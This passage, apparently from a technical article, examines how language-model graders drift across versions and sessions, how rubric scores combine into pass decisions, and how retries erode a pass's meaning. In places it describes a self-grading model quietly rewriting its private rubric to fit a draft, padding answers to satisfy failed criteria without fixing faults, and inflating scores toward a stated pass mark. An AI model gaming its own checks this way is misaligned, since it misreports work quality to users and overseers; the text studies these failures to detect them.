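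Raters don't always converge, however. In *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015) analysed observers' ratings of 458 middle-school teachers over two years. They extended a G-theory model to separate changes in teaching from changes in the observers' standards, since either could shift average scores. Teaching quality changed little, but the observers' standards drifted a great deal in their first days and continued to drift for nearly two years. By the end, the observers differed from one another more than at the start.

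Drift also limits how long a correction for a rater's severity remains useful. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, studied four components of the clinical skills examination for American doctors. They estimated each rater's severity at one time, used the estimates to adjust later scores, and examined how much rater error the adjustment removed. Over a period of months the adjustments could become much less useful, and in some cases they became counterproductive. For example, if a rater who marks one point too low in January has returned to normal by June, adding a point to the June marks introduces an error.

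### Which causes apply to models

People's grading standards may drift because they tire, learn from the work they mark, or develop shared norms with other markers. None of these causes applies to a model with fixed weights that grades each review in a new prompt, since nothing carries over from one review to the next. Its scores may vary from run to run, but they don't depend on the order in which it grades the reviews.

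In a long conversation, earlier reviews and scores stay in the model's context and can influence later scores, much as past essays influence an examiner. This is the closest counterpart to learning. A model may also apply its instructions less reliably as the conversation grows, which loosely resembles fatigue. Shared norms come mostly from training, so they can change all at once when the developer releases a new version.

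Drift in model grading can therefore come from a replaced model, from a long session or from a revised rubric.

| Source of drift | What changes | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The model's weights or its grading instructions | Have both versions grade the same stored texts |
| Session | The conversation before each grading | Regrade the saved drafts in new prompts, in shuffled order |
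| Criteria | The rubric | Regrade earlier answers under the new rubric |

### Replacing the grader

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer models grade more strictly. They used 348 research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences, for which human reviewers had already identified weaknesses. An older and a newer version of each of three open-weight models scored the same proposals under the same instructions, so any systematic change in the scores came from the new version.

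Forty-eight of the proposals were anchors, including 12 sound ones and 12 with known flaws. For the others, a positive change in the average score means the newer version was more lenient.

| Upgrade | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Share of top 30% replaced (%) | Replacement beyond that from rerunning one version (points) | Pairs with tied scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | +0.33 | 37 | 12 | 18 |
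| Gemma 3 to 4 | −0.11 | 39 | 35 | 26 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | +0.45 | 59 | 14 | 86 |

Qwen and Mistral became more lenient, and the small change in Gemma's average could be due to chance. In two later comparisons of commercial models on the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger model was 0.42 more lenient than its smaller one. A developer therefore can't predict whether scores will be higher or lower just from knowing that a grader is newer. Sunkavalli's five comparisons of essay graders had also shown that updates can change severity considerably.

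The newer Mistral gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. Selecting the top 30 percent of 300 proposals means choosing 90, but only about 21 had a different score. At least 69 of the 90 places therefore depended on how the selection procedure broke ties. Choosing at random would have replaced 70 percent of the old set on average, not much more than the 59 percent that Zhang and Yang observed.

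The upgrade did not cause all of that turnover. Rescoring the proposals with the same version of Mistral already replaced about 45 percent of the selected set, so the older version was unreliable too. By this measure, Gemma's upgrade disrupted the ranking more, even though its average score hardly moved. The new Gemma scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did, and the strongest third 0.43 standard deviations higher.

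The new scores are probably better. The old Gemma overrated flawed proposals, and its average scores for sound and flawed anchors differed by 1.00 standard deviation, compared with 3.92 for the new version. But an 8 no longer represents the same quality as before, so a developer who keeps the old pass mark will be applying a different standard.

### Shifts, reorderings and collapses

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a text x as

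s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight it gives each quality, b for its general leniency, and g for the rule that turns the result into a mark. A new version can change any of these.

If only b changes, all the scores rise or fall together and the order of the texts stays the same. The developer can correct for this, for instance by subtracting a point from each score if the scale is even. If w changes, the order changes as well. Two code reviews that both got a 7 might now get a 6 and an 8 because the new version gives more weight to evidence and less to clarity. No conversion table can reproduce this, since it would have to turn the same 7 into two different scores, so the developer must have the new model grade everything again. If g becomes flat, nearly every text gets the same score, and neither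 a correction nor regrading under the same instructions will help.

Real upgrades can combine these changes. The Qwen upgrade was mostly a general shift, and a correction fitted to 40 or more ordinary proposals usually removed most of the change in the average score. But even a line fitted to all the proposals explained less than 8 percent of the variation in how far individual scores moved. Such a correction can therefore make pass rates comparable across versions without making individual decisions comparable.

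Mistral's scores collapsed at the last step of grading, where the model turns its assessment into a number. The new version still wrote a different justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed anchors than in sound ones, whereas the old version had found fewer. Paraphrasing the instructions restored some of the spread in the new version's scores, and its scores on a set of code reviews had not collapsed at all. A model grading its own review could fail the same way, correctly listing the faults and then giving its usual score of 8. The list of faults would then be a better guide to the review's quality than the score.

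Even a simple shift in scores can change which proposals pass. When Zhang and Yang had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score the full set of proposals, the two versions disagreed on whether a proposal passed in 33 percent of cases. Calibrating on the anchors reduced this to 19 percent.

Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, simulated human raters and found that changes in their severity barely affected how accurately a statistical model classified responses. Changes in their ability to tell good responses from bad ones mattered more. Severity still matters when a self-applied rubric has a fixed pass mark.

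### Drift during a session or revision loop

In a revision loop, a model's self-score might rise from 6 to 9 over four rounds because the drafts improved, or because the model began grading more leniently.

There is good reason to suspect that a model's earlier scores influence its later ones. Baird and colleagues cite earlier research in which human supervisors disagreed less with an examiner's mark when they could see it. A model in its fourth round can see all its earlier scores and its own account of the improvements it has made. GPT-5 also rated patches less accurately when it had just written them, which supports the same suspicion.

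There is little direct evidence of score drift. Anthropic took steps against it when building its separate evaluator but published no measurements of it. In the closest experiment, a small one, Zhang and Yang put 40 proposals through six rounds of revision. A judge commented on each version, and an unrelated model revised it. They then had the judge score the results again, to check that lucky scores hadn't inflated the gains, and had judges from another model family score them too.

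The final versions scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than the originals, even in the fresh gradings. Revision with the judge's comments beat generic revision by only 0.06 on the outside judges' scores, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and Yang found no sign that the proposals had become tailored to one judge's quirks, but they could rule out only judge-specific gains of about 0.26 or more.

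This result is mildly reassuring about revision against a separate judge, but it is weak evidence about self-grading. The writer and the judge were different models, and the judge started from a new prompt each time, so its standard could not drift as earlier rounds accumulated. The experiment tested whether the proposals adapted to a fixed standard.

A developer can test a self-grading loop for drift by saving every draft, shuffling them and having the model grade each one in a new prompt. If the scores rose from 6 to 9 in the loop but are all near 7 in the new prompts, the grading standard drifted. Some of the difference will come from moving the drafts out of the model's own turn, but that would affect the first draft too. The useful comparison is therefore between the rise in score from first draft to last in the loop and the same rise in the new prompts.

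### Criteria that change after grading begins

The term "criteria drift" comes from Shankar and colleagues' *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which studied nine practitioners as they built automatic checks for language model outputs. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover which criteria they want by grading. The practitioners added and reinterpreted criteria as they graded, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen.

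Changing a rubric after grading has begun often improves it. A developer who writes a rubric for code reviews may not think of incomplete batches until a review misses one, and should add the criterion then. But scores from before and after the change are not comparable until the developer has the earlier reviews regraded under the new rubric.

A model that writes its own rubric can also revise it to suit a draft it has already written. Suppose the rubric requires the model to test its new function on several inputs, and the model hasn't done so. The model could run the tests, or it could replace the criterion with "considers edge cases", which the draft already satisfies. Either would raise the score. If the rubric is private, as in OpenAI's tip for GPT-5, the user can't tell which the model did. A developer can prevent this by storing the rubric before the model begins to write and allowing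 changes only between tasks.

### Detecting whether the system or the judge changed

When a company uses a model as a judge to monitor a product, a fall in the average score could mean either that the product has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to distinguish these using anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Changes to the product don't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores for them move relative to the human scores, the judge has changed.

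In Li's main setup, the judge rescores one of 200 anchors, drawn at random, after every five items from the product. A running test accumulates evidence that the judge has changed. It works like a series of bets that start with a stake of 1. For a test of leniency, the stake after n anchor gradings is

e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ, where eᵢ = 1 + λᵢ(gᵢ − g₀).

Here gᵢ is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and g₀ is the average of gᵢ at the start. The size of the bet, λᵢ, depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Testing five criteria in each direction takes ten tests, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 percent however long the monitoring continues. When Li repeated a conventional test after every new observation, it gave false alarms in 75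 percent of streams where nothing had changed.

A second set of tests checks for a fall in the product's scores. If only these tests raise an alarm, it is taken to mean that the product changed. If the anchor tests raise an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, it is taken to mean that the judge changed. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the product alarm before there is enough evidence from the anchors.

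Li tried this with human-rated chatbot answers, replacing one Gemini model with another that was slightly more lenient. Scores changed by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs. On a second data set, of summaries, they detected it in 50 of 60. The method never attributed the change to the product, but its alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge was unlikely to trigger it. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowers scores. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified a judge change in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and in all 120 on the summaries.

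The anchors have to supply evidence quickly. In a test with an artificial shift in the judge's scores, Li used only 50 anchors and rescored one after every 20 items. The method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. Small shifts also take time to find, even in the main setup. The median delay for the lenient Gemini model was 498 items on the chatbot answers, or about 100 anchor gradings. A user who has a model score ten reviews will not notice a shift of that size.

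Half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt also contained a real decline in the product. Li's method returns only one verdict, and when both alarms go off close together it reports a change in the judge, because a changed judge makes the product's scores untrustworthy. The decline then goes unreported until someone investigates further.

### When the writer and the grader change together

When a model grades its own work against a rubric, upgrading the model changes both the work and the grading. If the average self-score rises from 6 to 8 after an upgrade, the new version may be writing better reviews or grading more leniently, and collecting more of its self-scores won't show which.

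A crossed design helps here too, with each version grading both versions' reviews of the same code changes, as in this invented example.

| | Old version grades | New version grades |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's reviews | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| New version's reviews | 6.5 | 8.0 |

The self-scores are the 6.0 and the 8.0, and the other two cells explain the rise between them:

8.0 − 6.0 = (6.5 − 6.0) + (7.0 − 6.0) + (8.0 − 7.0 − 6.5 + 6.0) = 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5.

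The old version grades the new reviews 0.5 points higher than the old ones. The new version grades the old reviews 1.0 point higher than the old version did, although the reviews haven't changed. The remaining 0.5 points appear only when the new version grades its own reviews. This could be self-preference, or the new version may recognise improvements that the old one missed. The old version may also have favoured its own reviews, in which case its 0.5-point difference understates the improvement.

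The table shows that the new version gives higher marks, but not whether its standard is worse. To find that out, the developer needs anchors with known verdicts. Suppose the developer has 40 stored reviews by other authors, of which 20 are sound and 20 miss a real fault.

| Grader | Sound anchors | Anchors that miss a fault | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| New version, if its standard is softer | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
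| New version, if it discriminates better | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

In both cases, the new version scores the anchors 1.0 point higher on average. Most of the increase goes to reviews that should fail in the first case, and all of it goes to reviews that should pass in the second.

Neither version wrote the anchors, so the anchors can't explain the last 0.5 points. They also can't rule out that both versions favor complete templates and that the new reviews are only more complete. The developer would have to check whether the new reviews identify more of the real faults, for example by running the code.

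Anchors can miss a change in grading if they come from a different kind of task. Mistral's scores, for example, collapsed on research proposals but not on code reviews. Anchors should also span a wide range of the old grader's scores. The old version of Gemma gave all of Zhang and Yang's anchors between 6 and 8 points, and a correction fitted to 24 of them increased the average difference between versions on other proposals from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. About 24 well-chosen anchors were enough to diagnose a grader whose scores hadn't collapsed, but Li needed 200 to detect a subtle change reliably.

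Examination boards routinely use anchors. In the English system that Baird and colleagues studied, the chief examiner marked some answers in advance, and the software added them to the markers' queues without identifying them. Measurement Inc., an American test-scoring company, used expert-scored responses to track severity from one round of testing to the next. It found that essay scoring drifted somewhat in both directions, but the cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point on the reporting scale.

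A developer who relies on a hosted model should grade the anchors and a sample of reviews before the upgrade, because the provider may withdraw the old version. After that, the new version can still grade the old reviews, but the old version can no longer grade the new ones. In the example, the old version's grade of 6.5 for the new reviews would be missing. The new version's grades would put the improvement at 1.0 point, twice the old version's estimate, and the developer could not tell how much of the difference was self-preference.

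## How criterion scores become a pass

Even a grader with a consistent standard has to combine its scores on several criteria into one decision. Adding the scores can hide a low score on the criterion that mattered most, and a pass is weaker evidence of quality when the model can retry until it passes.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

Suppose the developer learns about incomplete batches and adds a sixth criterion to the five-step template: "Reports what the function returns when the number of records is not a multiple of 100." The pass mark stays at 80 percent, and the score is still the weighted sum of the marks divided by the total weight.

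If all six criteria have equal weight, the polished review that approves the faulty code gets full marks on five and none on the sixth, so it scores 83 percent and passes. The two-sentence review that finds the bug gets marks only for its evidence and for the output, so it scores 33 percent and fails.

Missing a criterion costs a review that criterion's share of the total weight. If the pass mark is c, an otherwise perfect review can miss criterion i, which has weight wᵢ, and still pass whenever

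wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ) ≤ 1 − c.

The sixth criterion has 17 percent of the weight, and a review can lose 20 percent and still pass. The polished review would fail if the sixth criterion had slightly more than 1.25 times the weight of each other criterion. The two-sentence review would pass only if that criterion had at least 15 times the weight of each other one. Longer rubrics make it easier to compensate for a missed criterion, because each criterion has a smaller share of the weight. With 20 equally weighted criteria, a review can miss any four and still pass.

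The developer could instead combine the marks with the grouped rule, under which a group's weight counts toward the score only if the review meets every criterion in that group. Here, "weigh the evidence" and the new criterion form one group, and the other four steps form another.

| Rule | Polished review, misses the bug | Two-sentence review, finds it | Polished review, finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
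| Weighted sum, pass at 80% | 83%, pass | 33%, fail | 100%, pass |
| Minimum on every criterion | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Minimum on the new criterion only | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Two groups, pass at 80% | 67%, fail | 33%, fail | 100%, pass |
| One overall score | Depends on the grader | Depends on the grader | Depends on the grader |

Requiring a minimum score on every criterion prevents high scores on some criteria from making up for a failing score on another. Anthropic's separate evaluator for applications used a hard threshold of this kind. But this requirement gives the grader more chances to fail good work. If a grader marks a met criterion as met 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a perfect review passes all six criteria only 74 percent of the time, and with 20 criteria it passes 36 percent of the time.

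Setting a minimum score on the new criterion alone gives the correct result for all three reviews, but only because the developer already knew which fact was decisive. Grouping requires less knowledge, since the developer only has to decide which criteria belong together. But it still adds up the group scores, so the polished review that misses the bug outscores the short one that finds it.

### The same criteria under different arithmetic

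*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how much the arithmetic matters by keeping the criteria fixed and changing how a judge's verdicts turn into a score. Its main experiments used medical questions, each with its own checklist, typically of 20 to 30 items.

In one experiment, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the score. In the grouped versions of the rubric, an answer had to meet every criterion in a group. The paper's own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, which voids the whole group if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

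| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice changed the score no more than a paraphrase that kept the meaning, which moved it by about one point. Mentioning one more item more than made up for the loss. Grouping removed the reward for mentioning items, but deleting the advice still lowered the score by almost the same amount as before. The deletion lowered the score noticeably only with the rewritten groups, and even then by just 2.2 points.

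The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with each kind of score as its reward. They measured *coverage*, the score on criteria written for each question, and *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and training had not used. The physicians' criteria include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
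|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. Answers had become four times as long, but cutting them by 42 percent hardly helped, so length was not the main cause. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. The training material was not the cause either, since a model that only imitated example answers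 from the same collection reached 66.3.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, and using a single overall score recovered nearly 40 percent. These comparisons are good evidence that summing separate marks caused some of the loss, but they don't show that a strict all-or-nothing rule is best. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and one that merged everything into a single group reached 36.9.

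No alternative came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness rose by 16 points in writing but fell by 11.2 in science, where changing only the arithmetic recovered at most 3.2 points. The scores came from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians on such criteria slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65).

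A model that only grades itself against a pass mark receives no such training, so the drops in the second table don't predict what will happen to it. The edits to untrained answers are closer to this case, although the judge there was also a separate model.

### One overall score

A grader asked for one overall score reads the whole rubric and weighs the criteria itself, so there are no separate marks to add. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compared this approach with more elaborate methods by having five models grade answers that experts had already scored.

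In the *single rubric* method, one prompt contains the whole rubric and the model returns one score. In the *list of items* method, the model judges each item separately, and the score is the sum of the verdicts. *Criteria decomposition* uses a model to split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, then fits their weights to artificial examples. In *metaprompting*, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail. *DSPy* is software that searches for instructions that reduce grading error on artificial examples.

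The table gives the average error across the five models, as a percentage of the scoring scale. Decomposition and the list of items suit different kinds of rubric, so each has results for only two of the four tasks.

| Method | Student essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | Agents ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.6 | 9.2 |
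| Criteria decomposition | 15.6 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Metaprompting | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| DSPy | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four tasks. On the biology answers, where a question could have up to 22 items, the list helped the three weaker models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric, though most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

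Dev and colleagues report that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction is relative to weaker baseline models that also used a single rubric, so it mostly measures the advantage of a better grader. The table is more useful for choosing a method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how marks are combined either. Decomposition also changed the wording of the criteria, and the experts had given each essay a single overall score, which favours a grader that does the same. All five models are also old.

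When a model scores its own work against a rubric, a single overall score also hides why the work passed. A grader that notices the lost records can rightly let them outweigh everything else, but if it overlooks them, it can give the polished review a 9, and no separate criterion score will show the omission.

### An alternative from item response theory

Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse examination questions, offers a different way to combine separate marks. It treats each mark as evidence about an underlying quality. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, applied it to rubrics with the formula

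P(response meets criterion j) = F(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)),

where z is the quality of the response and F is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination aⱼ is how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the criterion, and new verdicts refine them during training. The score is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, after allowing for a prior assumption that most responses are near average.

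Two responses with the same number of points can now get different scores. A strong response, for example, loses more for missing something easy than for missing something hard. In training Qwen3.5-4B, this reward raised the share of criteria the model met by 1.7 percentage points over the weighted sum, averaged over four data sets. For two other models the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each result comes from a single training run. The method also needed about half as many judge requests to match the weighted sum, because it can skip criteria whose verdicts would add little information.

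These gains are in the share of criteria met, which is close to what *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls coverage. In that study, coverage rose while appropriateness fell, so meeting more of the criteria is weak evidence of better judgment.

The method also assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality and that better responses are more likely to meet each of them. Yazdani and colleagues found that this quality explained 73 to 85 percent of the dependence between verdicts on their data. The assumption could cause problems on our six-criterion rubric. If reviews tend either to follow the whole template or to ignore it, the quality shared by most of the criteria will be template completion. The decisive criterion, finding the bug, may have little to do with template completion, and would then get a low discrimination.

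The effect is easiest to see if we replace the normal curve with a logistic one, because responses then rank by the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they meet. Suppose each template step has a discrimination of 1.5 and the new criterion has 0.2. The polished review that misses the bug gets 7.5, a polished review that finds it gets 7.7, and the two-sentence review gets 1.7. The statistical method therefore gives the decisive criterion even less influence than equal weights did.

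### How dependable is a pass?

Whatever rule produces the score, a pass mark makes errors near it more serious than errors elsewhere. A review that truly deserves a 3 will fail an 8-point pass mark even if the grader is 2 points too generous. Robert Brennan and Michael Kane therefore proposed an index in 1977 that takes the pass mark λ into account:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(p) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ)].

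With one grading per review, the earlier example had a variance between reviews, σ²(p), of 1.2 and an absolute error variance, σ²(Δ), of 1.1. If the pass mark is 8 and the average self-score, μ, is also 8, then

Φ(8) = 1.2 / (1.2 + 1.1) = 0.52.

Now suppose the model becomes more lenient and adds 1.5 points to every review, good or bad. The average rises to 9.5, (μ − λ)² becomes 2.25, and

Φ(8) = (1.2 + 2.25) / (1.2 + 2.25 + 1.1) = 0.76.

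The pass decisions look much more dependable, although the grader is no better at distinguishing good reviews from bad ones. (This calculation ignores that a real scale capped at 10 would also reduce the variances.) Subtracting 1.5 points from every review would have raised the index by the same amount, because only the distance between the average and the pass mark matters.

Brennan derives the index Φ(λ) by measuring how well two gradings agree about a review's distance from the pass mark, as a share of the greatest possible agreement. The term (μ − λ)² is the agreement expected by chance, as between gradings of two different reviews. Removing it from the numerator and denominator gives the ordinary dependability coefficient, which is 0.52 for both averages. Φ(λ) can therefore never be lower than that coefficient. *Using Generalizability Theory to Estimate the Dependability of Individual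 Cut Scores* (2025) illustrates the difference with a neuroticism questionnaire, on which cut scores could be more dependable than the scores as a whole.

A developer can also count how often two gradings reach the same decision. If the scores follow a normal curve, two independent gradings agree on 67 percent of reviews when the average is 8 and on 81 percent when it is 9.5. But the pass rate also rises, from 50 to 84 percent, and gradings agree more often by chance when most reviews pass. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, falls slightly, from 0.35 to 0.30. To show how dependable the passes are, a developer should therefore report the pass rate and a chance-corrected figure alongside the agreement rate. The developer still needs to check whether the passed reviews were right.

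### Retrying until a pass

A model that can try again gets several chances to pass the same wrong answer. Suppose half of its answers are right. On each grading, a right answer passes 90 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent. With a single grading, the chance that a passed answer is right is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82 percent.

Suppose the model may instead grade an unchanged answer up to five times, stopping at the first pass. A wrong answer then fails only if it fails all five gradings, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Nearly every right answer also passes, but most would have passed the first time.

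| Gradings allowed | Wrong answers that pass (%) | Right answers that pass (%) | Passed answers that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 82 |
| 2 | 36 | 99 | 73 |
| 3 | 49 | 99.9 | 67 |
| 5 | 67 | over 99.9 | 60 |
| 10 | 89 | over 99.9 | 53 |

With unlimited gradings, every answer eventually passes, so a pass is no evidence that the answer is right. A false-pass rate of 20 percent isn't unusually high. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such error rates, cites a model that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. At those rates, if half the answers were right, the chance that a passed answer was right would fall from 71 percent with one grading to 53 percent with up to five.

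The calculation assumes that the answer stays the same, that its chance of passing never changes and that each grading is independent of the others. Independence is doubtful when one model does all the grading. If the model always passes the same fifth of wrong answers and always fails the rest, repeated grading never passes more than that fifth. Real graders probably fall between full independence and this fixed pattern. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by letting the false-pass rate vary across wrong answers. If half the wrong answers passed 40 percent of the time and the other half never passed, five gradings would pass 46 percent of all wrong answers, and 68 percent of passed answers would be right.

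The developer could also use repeated gradings to make passing harder. If an answer had to pass both of two gradings, 4 percent of wrong answers and 81 percent of right ones would pass, so 95 percent of passed answers would be right. These figures also assume that the gradings' errors are independent, but a wrong answer whose error the grader consistently misses would pass every time.

### Fresh attempts and real revisions

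If the model writes a new answer after each failure instead of regrading the old one, and each attempt has an even chance of being right regardless of earlier failures, then 82 percent of passed answers are right no matter how many attempts are allowed. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the general formula. If b is the chance that an attempt is wrong and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong is b/s, here 0.10/0.55, or 18 percent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for multi-step reasoning, where more retries make the model less likely to run out of attempts but do not make the accepted results more accurate.

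Fresh attempts often aren't independent of earlier failures, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again. Suppose a model always gets the same half of the problems right and the other half wrong. Five fresh attempts then have the same effect as five gradings of one answer, and only 60 percent of passed answers are right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models produced more false passes on programming problems whose tests were incomplete. Resampling could not remove those false passes, so no number of attempts would bring a weak model to the level of a sufficiently strong one. When they counted the harm done by false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

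A genuine revision can correct a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right answer that the grader rejected. Suppose each revision corrects 30 percent of wrong answers and spoils 10 percent of right ones, and the grader behaves as before. After up to five rounds, 77 percent of passed answers are right, compared with 60 percent from regrading alone. The share of all tasks that end with a right answer that passes also rises, from 45 percent after one round to 74 percent. But a pass is still slightly less reliable than after a single grading, when 82 percent of passed answers are right, because the answers that reach later rounds are mostly wrong. To keep the figure at 82 percent, revised answers would have to be right as often as first drafts.

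This also assumes that revised wrong answers are no more likely to pass than the originals, which is unlikely when the model can see which criteria it failed. If the polished review loses points on "answers an objection", the model can add an objection without fixing the bug. Suppose such changes correct no errors but raise a wrong answer's chance of passing by 10 percentage points each round, from 20 percent in the first to 60 percent in the fifth. After five rounds, 93 percent of wrong answers will have passed, and only about 52 percent of passed answers will be right.

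*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) shows that the pass rate can keep rising while the share of right answers falls. A score threshold is therefore an unreliable signal to stop revising. Another revision is worthwhile only if it will correct more answers than it damages. To estimate that, a developer needs someone to check the answers before and after at least a few revisions. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) offers a stopping procedure that keeps the expected share of wrong answers among the accepted ones below a chosen limit, even when the model adapts to the grader's feedback.

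### Teachers who knew the pass mark

Graders may also adjust a score because they know where the pass mark is. The best-known evidence comes from New York's Regents Examinations, which high school students must pass to graduate. Until 2012, teachers at a student's own school graded the papers. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examines 1.6 million New York City exams from 2004 to 2010. The important pass marks on these exams were 55 and 65 out of 100.

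The scores clustered at the pass marks. Andrews (2016), writing for Stanford's education school, reports that students were five times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Luck and ability can't explain this jump, because students did not know how their answers would convert into a final score and so could not aim for exactly 65.

Dee and colleagues measured the pile with a *bunching test*. They counted the exams at each score and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the scores close to the pass marks. The curve estimates how many exams would have received those scores without manipulation. They then compared it with the actual counts:

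manipulated exams = ½ × (exams missing just below the pass mark + extra exams at or just above it).

By this estimate, teachers pushed about 6 percent of all exams over a pass mark, including 44 percent of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. This was no more common at schools under pressure from performance targets, or at schools that could earn bonuses for good results, than at other schools. Dee and colleagues think the teachers mainly wanted to help their students.

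The rules had also required teachers to rescore mathematics and science papers that first got between 60 and 64, but not those that got 65 or 66. Only failing scores got another chance, as with a model that retries until it passes. Dee and colleagues rule out honest regrading as the full explanation, because the extra mathematics and science papers were almost all at exactly 55 or 65, whereas corrected errors would have been spread over a wider range. When the state ended the regrading in 2011, manipulation fell by about 80 percent. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

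### Can the test detect bunching in self-scores?

The test doesn't transfer easily to a short rubric. Dee and colleagues had scores from 0 to 100 and fitted a curve with seven coefficients. The five-step template has only 11 possible totals, and excluding 6, 7 and 8 because they are near the pass mark would leave eight. A curve with seven coefficients would fit eight points almost perfectly whatever the grader had done.

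Models may also give certain scores more often regardless of the pass mark. One version of Mistral gave 93 percent of proposals the same score. A revision loop stops as soon as a draft reaches the pass mark, so a developer who looks only at final scores will see them cluster there even if the grader doesn't inflate scores. Dee and colleagues avoided the same problem by using only each student's first attempt at an exam.

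A developer can get around these difficulties by changing the pass mark, which the New York researchers could not do. The model grades the same stored first drafts in new prompts that state a pass mark of 7, 8 or 9, or none. If the model favours 8 regardless of the pass mark, scores will cluster there in every condition. If the cluster moves with the pass mark, the model is adjusting its scores to the pass/fail decision. For example, 8s might rise from 15 percent of scores with no pass mark to 35 percent with a pass mark of 8, while 7s fall from 30 percent to 10. About 20 percent of the drafts would then have passed only because the prompt stated the pass mark.

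Hiding the pass mark from the model and having ordinary software compare the total with it would prevent this adjustment. But neither the test nor the precaution addresses leniency that raises all scores equally, which Dee and colleagues say their method can't detect either. The review that approved the faulty batch function gave itself 10 out of 10, 2 points above the pass mark, so it would not have added to a cluster of scores at 8.

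## What happens when a model writes to the rubric

A model that knows the criteria before it starts writing can raise its score by including what they require, even if the grader isn't lenient. This sometimes improves the work, but at other times it only makes the text match the criteria more closely.

### Showing a model the rubric

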